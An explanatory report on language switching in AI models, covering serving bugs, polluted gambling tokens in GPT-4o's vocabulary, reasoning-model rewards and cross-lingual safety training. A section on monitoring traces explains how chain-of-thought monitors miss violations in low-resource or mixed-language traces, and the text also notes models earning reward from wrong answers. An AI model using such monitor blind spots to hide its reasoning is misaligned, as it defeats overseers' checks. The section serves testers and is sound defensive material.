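ChatGPT malfunctioned more dramatically on 20 February 2024. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* reported that users had posted replies that switched between languages, invented words and repeated phrases. The Washington Times (2024) described replies that mixed Spanish and English, and a conversation about jazz albums in which ChatGPT wrote "Happy listening!" over and over.

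OpenAI's incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), attributes the fault to an optimisation introduced that day. The kernels, small programs that do the model's arithmetic, gave incorrect results on some GPU configurations. In OpenAI's simplified account, the model chose slightly wrong numbers for its tokens. Neighbouring numbers in a vocabulary can stand for unrelated words in different languages, so even a small error could produce nonsense. ChatGPT was working normally about seven and a half hours after OpenAI announced its investigation.

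Software faults can also produce foreign text that makes sense. In autumn 2025, some users of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, received answers that changed language partway through. In one, Codex explained in English where a program used a certain function, then switched to Korean to advise what to change if the user removed the function.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) attributes the language switching to a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model to tokens that fit a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training. OpenAI estimated that it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The bug probably caused the Korean words indirectly, by giving the model an unfamiliar sequence to continue, after which the model's own logits favored Korean. A fluent, relevant switch therefore does not prove that the fault began in the model.

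### Gambling slogans as single tokens

A model's vocabulary can contain unsuitable material before training begins. In May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Princeton doctoral student Tianle Cai examined its publicly available vocabulary. Many of the longest Chinese tokens resembled phrases from pornography, gambling and spam sites. *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) recounts what followed, starting with a report in MIT Technology Review.

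Such phrases enter a vocabulary through byte-pair encoding, a common way to build one. The method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. Ordinary Chinese sentences vary, but advertisers repeat the same slogan across many pages, so the whole slogan eventually becomes one token. The name of a lottery game, 大发快三, appears 67 times on one Chinese news page in a public training dataset, mostly at the top and bottom.

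*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) is the most detailed study. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the Language Confusion Gate, worked with experts in Chinese linguistics and other fields to label every token of more than two Chinese characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary. They classed 773 of these (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 related to gambling and 219 to pornography. The older GPT-4 vocabulary had no polluted tokens, while Qwen's had 48 and DeepSeek's 17. Gambling and pornography together account for about 41% of the labelled tokens in the preprint, but Pinheiro gives just over 23% for the published conference version.

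Common tokens tend to enter a vocabulary early, so a token's position gives a rough idea of how often it appeared in the text used to build the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues estimated from these positions that the name of a Japanese pornographic actress appeared about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello". They also estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into a public dataset at that rate and built a new vocabulary, her name landed at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's. OpenAI has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

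### Why rarely trained tokens misbehave

A model learns how to use a token from the texts that contain it. Developers may build the vocabulary from one collection of text, then clean the text more thoroughly before training the model. A slogan can then have its own token but hardly ever appear in the training text.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by asking OpenAI's models to explain or repeat a single token. These are some of the success rates:

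| Model | Explains normal tokens | Explains polluted tokens | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2% | 46.2% | 96.7% | 51.7% |
| o4-mini | 91.4% | 39.7% | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4-turbo is a useful comparison because its older vocabulary splits the same slogans into smaller, familiar tokens. It repeated all of them. The other models failed about half the time or more, although they could normally copy text they are given easily.

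Zhang and colleagues suspect that the slogans appeared in the pretraining data, often in long runs, but not in later training data. The model would then have learned that one gambling slogan follows another, but not how to handle them in a conversation. This could explain why a polluted token in the prompt tends to make the model produce others.

It doesn't explain why a model would write the first slogan unprompted. Training lowers the probability of tokens that don't come next in the text, so a token that hardly ever appears there should become very unlikely. A large embedding norm doesn't seem a promising explanation either, since the open model GPT-OSS has the same vocabulary and none of its Chinese tokens are in its high-norm group.

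### Gambling phrases in OpenAI's products in 2026

Reports of gambling slogans in OpenAI's products began to spread in January 2026, about 20 months after the release of GPT-4o. GPT-5, released in 2025, also had the polluted vocabulary. The vocabulary may explain why the stray text consists of slogans, but something else must have changed for them to appear so often.

*Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, an early thread that Ryan_Rosztoczy1 opened on OpenAI's forum, contains logs from several users. Most show the model trying to use a tool, such as one that edits a file, but writing the request out as text instead of making a valid one. Phrases such as 天天中彩票 ("win the lottery every day") were mixed into that text. One user received an endless stream of such text from GPT-5.2-Chat, even with web search off, and had to restart the server. Another saw Chinese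 text from GPT-5.3-Codex when the conversation was long, but not from the previous version on the same task.

The logs also contain ordinary language confusion. Codex writes the label "Commentary" before some tool requests. In the first user's log, a later request is instead labelled వ్యాఖ్యary, the Telugu word for "comment" with the end of the English word attached. In a Japanese user's log, the Armenian word for "comment" appears just before a lottery slogan. In both cases the model evidently produced a word with the right meaning in the wrong language, whereas the slogans have no such connection to the task.

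Tool-call settings may play a part. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a user could no longer reproduce the slogans after removing a limit of zero on tool calls and a ban on parallel calls, but wasn't sure that the change was the reason. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* reports similar strings from GPT-5.4, also with parallel tools inactive. Two reports are weak evidence, but a developer could easily test the idea by switching the settings on and off.

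By summer the slogans were also appearing after normal progress reports from scheduled tasks, as described in *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*. OpenAI's support team acknowledged the problem in late July and expected a future model update to solve it, according to *为什么 ChatGPT 总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 about pornography and gambling adverts in ChatGPT's titles. In mid-August the slogans reached ordinary users, appearing at the end of the titles that ChatGPT gives to conversations.

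These title errors became less common in September but didn't stop. On 16 October Pinheiro, who had been discussing human creativity with ChatGPT in Portuguese, found 彩在线 in a notification. The phrase is ambiguous but resembles the wording of online lottery sites. On 27 November OpenAI's community forum still had an active thread on gambling text in titles.

爱范儿 proposes that a small reasoning model writes the titles and sometimes fails to stop when the title is complete. It then has to keep generating tokens even though nothing sensible can follow. One title began with the Chinese for "create comic", followed by the Kannada word for "picture" and English notes such as "must Chinese 1-4 words", which look like leaked reasoning. In another, an Armenian word stem meaning "level" followed the Chinese for "fill in education". A failure to stop would explain why the stray text usually comes at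 the end. However, the article's evidence that titles come from a separate request dates from 2023, and OpenAI has not said how it produces them now.

The article's explanation of the slogans is weaker. 爱范儿 argues that data cleaning removed the slogans before training, so the model treats their tokens as meaningless and picks one when it is about to write gibberish. But the logs contain long runs of related gambling terms, which fits better with the model having seen such runs in pretraining. This evidence is not conclusive, because rarely trained tokens might also appear together if the lists of numbers the model stores for them had stayed similar.

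A filter that rejects titles containing known slogans would hide them but leave them in the vocabulary. Removing them is much harder because the model's stored lists correspond to its tokens, so OpenAI would have to retrain at least part of the model.

### Arabic and Hebrew words in English replies

From about 24 March 2026, ChatGPT users reported Arabic words in the middle of English sentences. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Users Report Random Arabic Words Appearing in English Responses* describes the fault as intermittent and distinguishes it from an older problem with displaying right-to-left text. Other users saw Hebrew, Armenian, Chinese or Russian. One user quoted by El País had seen the fault twice on a phone and once on a computer, so a fault in a single device is unlikely.

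At least some of the words had the right meaning. AI Productivity attributes the fault to GPT-5.4 and gives the example of داخل replacing the English word "inside". Подмосковье сегодня's *Восстание машин* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of a Daily Mail story, mentions a recipe containing the Arabic word for "low". A reader guessed that ChatGPT had meant low-fat yoghurt. Such words fit the account of shared representations, but it doesn't explain why the reports began in March.

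Press reports offered another explanation, computational efficiency. According to the Russian article, ChatGPT sometimes picks a token that needs less computation. The Syrian news agency SANA's report, *مستخدمون يرصدون إدراج كلمات عربية في محادثات إنكليزية عبر ChatGPT*, relays a New York Post claim that foreign words may appear when they are more efficient to process.

Ordinary sampling does not favor words that take fewer tokens. The model calculates a logit for every token before the software draws one, so the choice of token does not change the computation for that step. A word with fewer tokens would save later steps, but the softmax formula has no term for a word's length or the computation it requires, so this saving does not affect the draw. The published examples would save nothing anyway, because "inside" and "low" are common English words that take one token each.

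Training could create a preference for shorter text. Suppose a developer gives a correct reply a reward of 1 and subtracts 0.001 for each token. A correct 300-token reply scores 0.700. If a foreign word shortens the reply by two tokens, the score rises to 0.702, and reinforcement learning will slightly favour the shorter reply unless the scoring also penalises foreign words. No evidence shows that OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 this way, and such a penalty would not reward replacing a one-token English word with a foreign one.

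OpenAI has made no known statement explaining the Arabic words. AI Productivity lists the fault as "acknowledged", but there is no identifiable company statement to support that label. ChatGPT told some users that the words had slipped in by mistake, but this isn't evidence of the cause, since the model can't inspect the servers or the training data.

One blog post, nnewstech's *ChatGPT Glitch Sparks Alarm* (2026), claims that OpenAI blamed malicious actors who had mixed large amounts of Arabic text into its training data. No primary source confirms this, and the cause remains unknown. Added Arabic text would not explain Hebrew, Armenian or Russian words, and multilingual models are normally trained on large amounts of Arabic anyway.

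### Telling the causes apart

A tester who sees a foreign word should record the prompt, the settings, the model version, the time and the company that served the reply. Running the same prompts through another provider can help show whether the model or the machines running it caused the fault. In August 2025, this comparison would have shown Thai characters in replies from Anthropic's own API but not from Amazon's or Google's service.

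The comparison needs many replies because most of these faults are rare. If one reply in 200 from the first service contains a foreign word, a tester needs about 600 replies from the second, all without foreign words, to be 95% confident that its rate is lower. With only 100 replies, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no foreign words even if the rates were the same.

The dates of a fault also help identify its cause. A fault that starts and stops without a new model suggests a change to the servers, as in the ChatGPT breakdown. The gambling slogans have lasted through several model versions, which suggests a cause shared by those versions. But companies also change their servers and models without announcement, so a user can't always tell which one changed on a given day.

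An error that can't be reproduced may still come from a software fault. Anthropic's compiler bug affected only certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), which users can't control. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. OpenAI's Codex team therefore linked each user report to the exact hardware that produced the reply. The team also ran the same tests on each type of hardware, found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed them.

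Developers can make a more direct check, as can anyone with an open model. They take the text up to the first wrong-language token, run it through a version of the software known to work, and look at the probability of that token. The likely results depend on the cause:

| Cause | Same model on another service | Probability of the foreign token on working software |
|---|---|---|
| Server miscalculates probabilities | Error disappears | Very low |
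| Unlucky draw between close candidates | Error occurs at a similar rate | Moderate |
| Faulty training data, such as mismatched prompts and responses | Error occurs at a similar rate | High |

The Codex bug shows a limit of this check. Once a software fault has produced an unusual sequence of tokens, even working software may give the next Korean word a high probability. Developers would then have to examine the tokens before the switch and rerun the original prompt from the beginning.

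## Reasoning models that switch language: DeepSeek-R1, o1 and the PolyMath tests

Reasoning models also switch languages in their traces, which can happen without a fault in the software or training data. Developers train these models largely by rewarding correct final answers, and a correct answer can earn the same reward whatever language the model reasoned in.

### Why the reward leaves the language free

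*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a clear case of a model switching language. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning first. The training questions covered mathematics, programming and logic, where software can check the answers. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question. Each output earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following a format, such as putting the reasoning between two markers. Neither reward depended on which language the model used.

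The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each output with the others for the same question. If output i has a reward of rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A trace in English and a trace that is half in Chinese get the same advantage if both lead to the right answer, so training doesn't discourage mixing languages.

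GRPO can encourage language mixing, even when the reward depends only on correctness, if mixed traces happen to be right more often. Suppose 12 of the 16 outputs stay in one language and 5 of them are correct, while the other 4 mix languages and 3 of them are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct output has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantage then averages +0.5 for the mixed outputs and −0.17 for the single-language ones, so training will make mixing more likely.

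In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) examined versions of a small reasoning model saved at successive points in its training. The model mixed languages more as training went on, and its mixed-language outputs did better than single-language outputs in the same group.

R1-Zero became much better at reasoning during training. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. DeepSeek suggests that it mixed these two languages because most of its pretraining text was in them.

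### DeepSeek's language reward

DeepSeek trained its next model, R1, to write more readable traces. It first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then added a language reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A 5,000-word trace with 100 words in the wrong language earns 0.98. DeepSeek simply added this number to the other rewards.

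Such a small penalty has the least effect on questions that the model gets right only some of the time. If half the outputs in a group have wrong answers, a difference of 0.02 hardly changes the advantages. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, language may be the only difference between the outputs, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it.

Adding the rewards also lets a model earn language credit without solving the problem. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer with a trace entirely in the right language scores as much as a correct answer with a trace entirely in the wrong one. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) found that incorrect outputs received between 44% and 82% of the total reward in a model trained this way. Their language quality rose to nearly 100%, while the model's accuracy stayed low. The researchers then switched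 to a gated reward, which gives language credit only when the model solves the task.

Newer methods differ in what they check and how they combine rewards. According to *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026), a medical reasoning method called CURE-Med gives correctness a weight of 0.65, language 0.30 and format 0.05. It checks the language of the final answer only, so the trace can be in any language. Another method, M-Thinker, requires both the trace and the answer to pass a language check.

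DeepSeek tested its language reward on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Language consistency gradually fell during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, while programming scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer readable traces.

Li and colleagues cite this result as evidence that language consistency reduces R1's accuracy, but the experiment used one much smaller model and found little change in mathematics. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, slightly higher than R1-Zero, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language reward because R1 also had several other kinds of training.

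The reward did not solve the problem for most languages. DeepSeek optimised R1 for Chinese and English, and warns that the model may reason and reply in English when asked a question in another language.

### OpenAI's o1 in January 2025

The public first noticed these switches in o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. TechSpot describes reports that o1 began reasoning in English, changed to Chinese, Persian or another language, and then gave its final answer in English. One user said o1 switched to Chinese even though the conversation, which was more than five messages long, had contained no Chinese. The switches occurred in simple counting tasks as well as complex problems.

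Some researchers blamed the training data. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested that American developers might be using open datasets from China. Ted Xiao, of Google DeepMind, pointed to Chinese companies that supply expert-level reasoning data to AI developers. Either explanation could account for the switches to Chinese, but not for those to Persian.

Others thought that o1 used whichever language suited the problem. In Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT’s Algorithm ‘Think’ in Chinese?*, the engineer Rohan Paul suggested that some languages need fewer tokens for certain problems. This would matter only if OpenAI's training had favoured shorter traces. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at Hugging Face, compared the switches to his own habit of doing arithmetic in Chinese, where each digit is one syllable, but discussing unconscious bias in English because he learned about it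 in that language. A model could likewise associate a topic with the language in which it most often appeared.

Matthew Guzdial, a researcher at the University of Alberta, argued that a model has no concept of separate languages and treats everything as text. This fits DeepSeek's account, published the same month, that R1-Zero was not rewarded for staying in one language. But OpenAI did not give Gizmodo an explanation, and Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI pointed out that outsiders can't test such theories on a closed system. The foreign text could also have come from a summary of the trace, if that is what users saw.

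### Whether mixing helps

If mixing helps a model reason, suppressing it will make some answers worse. Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems in English and Chinese. They first compared how often several models switched languages on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. These are the results for the Chinese versions:

| Model | Problems with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
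| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 0.38% |

The count excludes mathematical notation. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, switched most often, averaging 7.2 switches per problem. It switched in only 0.6% of the English versions of the problems.

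Li and colleagues note that R1 switched languages on more problems than R1-Zero, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. They suggest their use of greedy decoding may explain the difference. But R1 also wrote a smaller share of its tokens in the other language, so its switches were more frequent but shorter. DeepSeek's reward would produce this kind of improvement, because it depends on the share of words in each language, not the number of switches.

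QwQ-32B-Preview often switched language for a short phrase or a technical term. In one Chinese trace, it used the English word "undefined" to describe division by zero. The English word is one token, while two Chinese translations are two tokens each. One of those translations can also mean "meaningless". The model also used stock English phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer", which it may have learned from its training examples. When it got stuck on a difficult problem, it sometimes changed language completely, but often still failed to find the answer.

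To test the effect of mixing languages, the researchers prevented the model from generating any English tokens when it answered Chinese prompts. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 problems. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

However, restricting the model to Chinese improved its performance on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which probably contains far more Gaokao-style problems in Chinese than in English. Without this restriction, the model still tended to switch to English, its usual language for mathematics.

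Blocking tokens is also a crude way to measure the value of mixing languages. It forces the model to continue with words it would not otherwise have produced, which could reduce accuracy even if mixing had no benefit. A model trained to reason entirely in Chinese might lose less accuracy.

The team then tried to separate useful switches from harmful ones. At each possible switching point, they ran the model to the end of the problem twice, once with a switch and once without. A switch was beneficial if only the switched version was correct, harmful if only the unswitched version was correct, and otherwise neutral. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the category from the model's hidden states, the direction of the switch and a few other details. As the model wrote, they blocked switches the probe classed as harmful and forced those it classed as beneficial.

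Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions. These gains varied considerably across five random splits of the data, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the largest gain was 3.3 points, or one more correct answer. One useful intervention replaced the Chinese name of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality with the English one.

These results come from one model, one pair of languages and one subject. They suggest that some mixing helps, but not that every switch is a deliberate strategy. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) go further and teach reasoning models to code-switch.

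### Switching on harder problems

Li and colleagues found slightly more frequent switching in longer traces, which harder problems tend to produce. The effect of difficulty can be far larger in other languages. Shafique and Marchisio tested five reasoning models and three ordinary ones on PolyMath, a set of mathematics problems with four levels of difficulty. The low level covers school mathematics, the medium level includes university mathematics, and the high and top levels contain competition and olympiad problems. They tested the models in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Russian, Swahili and Telugu.

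Each prompt told the model to think and answer in the language of the question. The researchers ran each test three times and scored traces and answers separately. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B changed abruptly in several languages between the low and medium levels:

| Language | Consistent traces, low level | Consistent traces, medium level | Accuracy, low level | Accuracy, medium level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
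| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

Its answers also changed language. The share in Bengali fell from 98.1% to 0.5%, and the share in Swahili fell from 85.3% to 1.6%. In Russian, trace consistency declined gradually, from 97.1% at the low level to 86.7% at the top.

In Swahili, the model's accuracy was higher on university mathematics than on school arithmetic. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that it did better on the harder problems because it had switched to a stronger language. This is plausible, but the levels contain different questions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the switch helped.

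Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward also can't directly explain this model's behaviour, because DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a Qwen model on about 800,000 examples to transfer R1's reasoning ability to a smaller model. R1 was optimised for Chinese and English, so the smaller model may have learned to solve hard problems mainly in those languages.

By contrast, the largest reasoning model in the test, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, produced no Arabic traces on Arabic prompts at any level. Asked in Arabic how much a woman earns by selling her ducks' eggs, it reasoned in English and then answered in Arabic. At the top level, at least 90% of its answers were in the right language for each of the eight languages.

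Shafique and Marchisio define a breakdown as a fall of at least 30 percentage points between neighbouring levels. By this measure, Qwen3 had no breakdowns in its traces or its answers. This means little for its Arabic traces, which started at 0% and could not fall further.

Answer consistency broke down in all four smaller reasoning models but in none of the three ordinary models. OLMo-3-7B-Think, for example, answered 77.6% of low-level Chinese problems in Chinese but only 13.9% of medium-level ones. A long English trace may make an English answer more likely, since the trace is part of the context when the model begins its answer. Qwen3 shows that a model can learn to switch back to the question's language, but it is the only larger reasoning model in the study, so its success may be due to its training rather than its size.

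The researchers also let two of the small models reason in any language, as long as they answered in the language of the question. At the top level, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still fell below 90% answer consistency in six of the eight languages, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning in seven.

### Compressed models

Many people run compressed versions of open models. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, in this study 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. Shafique and Marchisio compared three quantization methods, GPTQ, AWQ and AutoRound. These are the average changes across the eight languages, in percentage points:

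| Model | Method | Accuracy | Trace consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPTQ | −3.4 | −5.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AWQ | −2.5 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AutoRound | −0.8 | −6.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | GPTQ | −2.3 | +4.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | AWQ | −2.4 | +2.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | AutoRound | −1.1 | −0.2 |

AutoRound preserved accuracy best in both models but had the worst trace consistency of the three methods. Trace consistency changed much more in some languages than on average. Nearly all of OLMo's gain with GPTQ came from Chinese, where trace consistency rose from 11.3% to 44.2%. In the DeepSeek model, GPTQ lowered Russian trace consistency from 88.9% to 61.4%, while AWQ lowered it only to 86.6%. Results for the original model therefore don't reliably predict the language of a compressed version's traces.

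### A readable trace or a better answer

When a model reasons in the user's language, the user can check the reasoning, but the answer may be less accurate. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off in six open reasoning models by changing the language of the reasoning trace while keeping the questions the same. The test used 370 mathematics and science questions, each in 11 languages.

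Simply telling DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B which language to think in often failed. When asked in French to think in French about AIME problems, it wrote about 97% of its traces in English, and when asked in Japanese to think in Japanese, it wrote about 80% in Chinese.

The researchers then started the trace themselves with a sentence in the requested language, such as "By request, I will start thinking in French". The model continued from there and usually stayed in that language. These are the averages for two of the models:

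| Model and test | Traces in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, school mathematics | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, AIME | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |

On the AIME problems, each model lost about a third of its correct answers. On the easier school problems, the DeepSeek model lost none on average, although its traces were already mostly in the requested language. The AIME results support the explanation for the PolyMath results, since the same questions became harder when the models had to reason in the requested language.

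The effect of further training on this trade-off seems to depend on the method. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B DeepSeek model on as few as 100 examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. More of its traces were then in the right language, but accuracy still fell. *LANG* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from prompting a small Qwen model, which raised language consistency from 23.3% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy by 11.3%. The paper's own training method, which combines hints in several languages with a language reward, achieved nearly perfect consistency and improved multilingual reasoning. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to reflect how developers have trained these models, and may be avoidable.

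Until such training is common, the better choice depends on who needs to read the trace. A Thai student who wants to learn a method gains little from a correct answer with English reasoning, but someone who needs only the answer may prefer the model to reason in English. Translating the trace afterwards avoids the loss of accuracy, but a translation can hide or introduce mistakes that a user who can't read the original can't notice.

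### Monitoring traces in the languages models use

Developers also use monitors, which may be people or other models, to check traces for signs of harmful intentions or cheating. DeepSeek, for example, used a safety reward model that scored R1's traces as well as its answers. A monitor that works well in English may miss the same content in Bengali or in a mixture of languages.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a legibility score of 0 to any trace that leaves the language of the prompt, on the grounds that a monitor should flag unexpected switches. The paper acknowledges that this rule may not suit translation tasks or models that mainly reason in another language. The score can show that a trace switched language, but not whether a particular monitor can understand it. For example, all of Qwen3's traces on the Arabic problems would score 0, although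 an English-speaking reviewer could read them easily. A Swahili trace on a Swahili prompt would avoid this penalty even if no reviewer knew Swahili.

Testers can check this by inserting known violations into traces in each language the model uses, including traces that mix languages, and counting how many the monitor finds. They need to run the model on tasks as hard as those it will face in deployment to learn which languages it uses.

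Prompt difficulty can change how many violations a monitor catches. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of violations in English traces but only 60% in Bengali ones, and that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reasons in English whenever it doesn't use Bengali. At the trace rates measured on PolyMath, the monitor would catch about 61% of violations on low-level Bengali prompts and 94% on medium-level ones. Testing only medium-level prompts would hide the monitor's weakness in Bengali, while testing only low-level prompts would produce almost no English traces.

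On hard tasks, a trace can also become unreadable even if the model doesn't switch to another human language. The software company NashTech quotes an example from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Near the end of its training, Mythos began solving a card puzzle in ordinary language, but its writing gradually became incomprehensible. NashTech says the drift occurred on the hardest puzzles, so testers who used only easy ones could have missed it. A language detector might also miss it if the text still contained mostly English words.

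## What training in English changes in other languages: detoxification, unlearning and expressed values

Developers design most safety training mainly for English and a few other languages with plenty of data, as Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues note in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Languages share only some of a model's internal patterns, so researchers have to change a model in English and then measure the effects in other languages.

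### Training against toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models to avoid toxic text using only English examples. They used DPO, a form of preference training, on 24,576 prompts, each with a toxic continuation to reject and a harmless one to prefer. They then tested the models in 17 languages on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Each model wrote 25 short continuations per prompt, and an automatic scorer rated them. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, averaged over the languages:

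| Model | Before English training | After English training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The four larger models improved less, probably because the team adjusted less than 2% of their trainable weights. The training also made all six models' text somewhat less fluent.

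To explain the transfer, the team examined mGPT's 196,608 neurons and found 36 that were active on toxic English prompts and pushed the output towards toxic words. One of these raised the logits of "propaganda", "corrupt" and similar words in several languages, including Russian. When the researchers lowered the activity of all 36, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. English DPO had also lowered these neurons' activity in every language, so it worked outside English by suppressing neurons that the other languages use too.

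Toxicity fell more in languages that mGPT represents more like English. The team measured this similarity by checking how often they could use a sentence's hidden state to pick out its English translation from 200 candidates. The accuracy of this matching correlated with the percentage fall in toxicity, with a coefficient of 0.73. Spanish, Dutch and other Romance and Germanic languages improved most, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least. The last four also had the least training text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similarity to English from that of the amount of data. The toxicity scorer did not support any low-resource languages, where transfer might be weakest.

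Later work suggests that this success depends on the training method. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) tested knowledge editing, which changes selected weights to alter particular responses. For most models, edits made with English data gave much less protection on translated test prompts. Qwen2-7B was the main exception, but only with one of the editing methods. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that safety training transfers unreliably between languages.

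How well training in English transfers to other languages also depends on the task. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which training models to refuse harmful requests transferred poorly from English, even to Chinese. The difference may arise because a model must recognise that a request is harmful before refusing it, whereas it can avoid toxic text by making certain words less likely.

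### Unlearning facts in English only

Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge, such as personal details someone has asked a company to delete. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, tested what happens when developers do this only in English. They invented 40 people with seven attributes each, including job, religion and hobby, and wrote a question and answer about each attribute in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. They then trained two models, the strongly multilingual Qwen2-7B and Llama 2 7B, which learned mostly from English, on all 1,400 pairs until the models knew the answers almost perfectly.

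The team then used English examples to make the models forget some of the people. One of their two methods, gradient difference, minimises

loss = α × (average log probability of answers to forget) − (average log probability of answers to keep)

where α sets the strength of the forgetting. Lowering the loss makes the first group of answers less likely and the second group more likely. The other method, gradient ascent, uses only the first term.

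After unlearning, Qwen2 answered nearly every question in Chinese, whatever language the question was in. The usual scores compare the wording of a reply with a reference answer in the language of the question, so they made it look as if Qwen2 had forgotten everything except when asked in Chinese.

Word-overlap scores can rate a wrong answer in English above a correct answer in another language, as an invented example shows. Suppose the question is "What is Dana Reed's job?" and the reference answer is "She is a nurse". After unlearning, the model replies 她是一名护士, which is Chinese for "She is a nurse". The reply shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0 and the fact counts as forgotten. The wrong reply "She is a lawyer" scores 0.75 on a common measure of word overlap, because three of its four words match the reference in the same order.

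The researchers therefore asked ChatGPT whether each reply contained the same information as the reference, in whatever language. The two kinds of score gave very different results for Qwen2 after gradient difference:

| Language of question | Facts to forget, by wording | Facts to forget, by meaning | Facts to keep, by wording | Facts to keep, by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 43% | 0% | 90% |
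| German | 0% | 43% | 0% | 90% |
| Russian | 0% | 36% | 0% | 92% |
| Korean | 0% | 64% | 3% | 94% |
| Chinese | 64% | 64% | 86% | 94% |

The wording scores fell to zero even for facts the model was supposed to keep. An unlearning method that worked properly would not have caused this, so the zeros were a sign that the scores were wrong.

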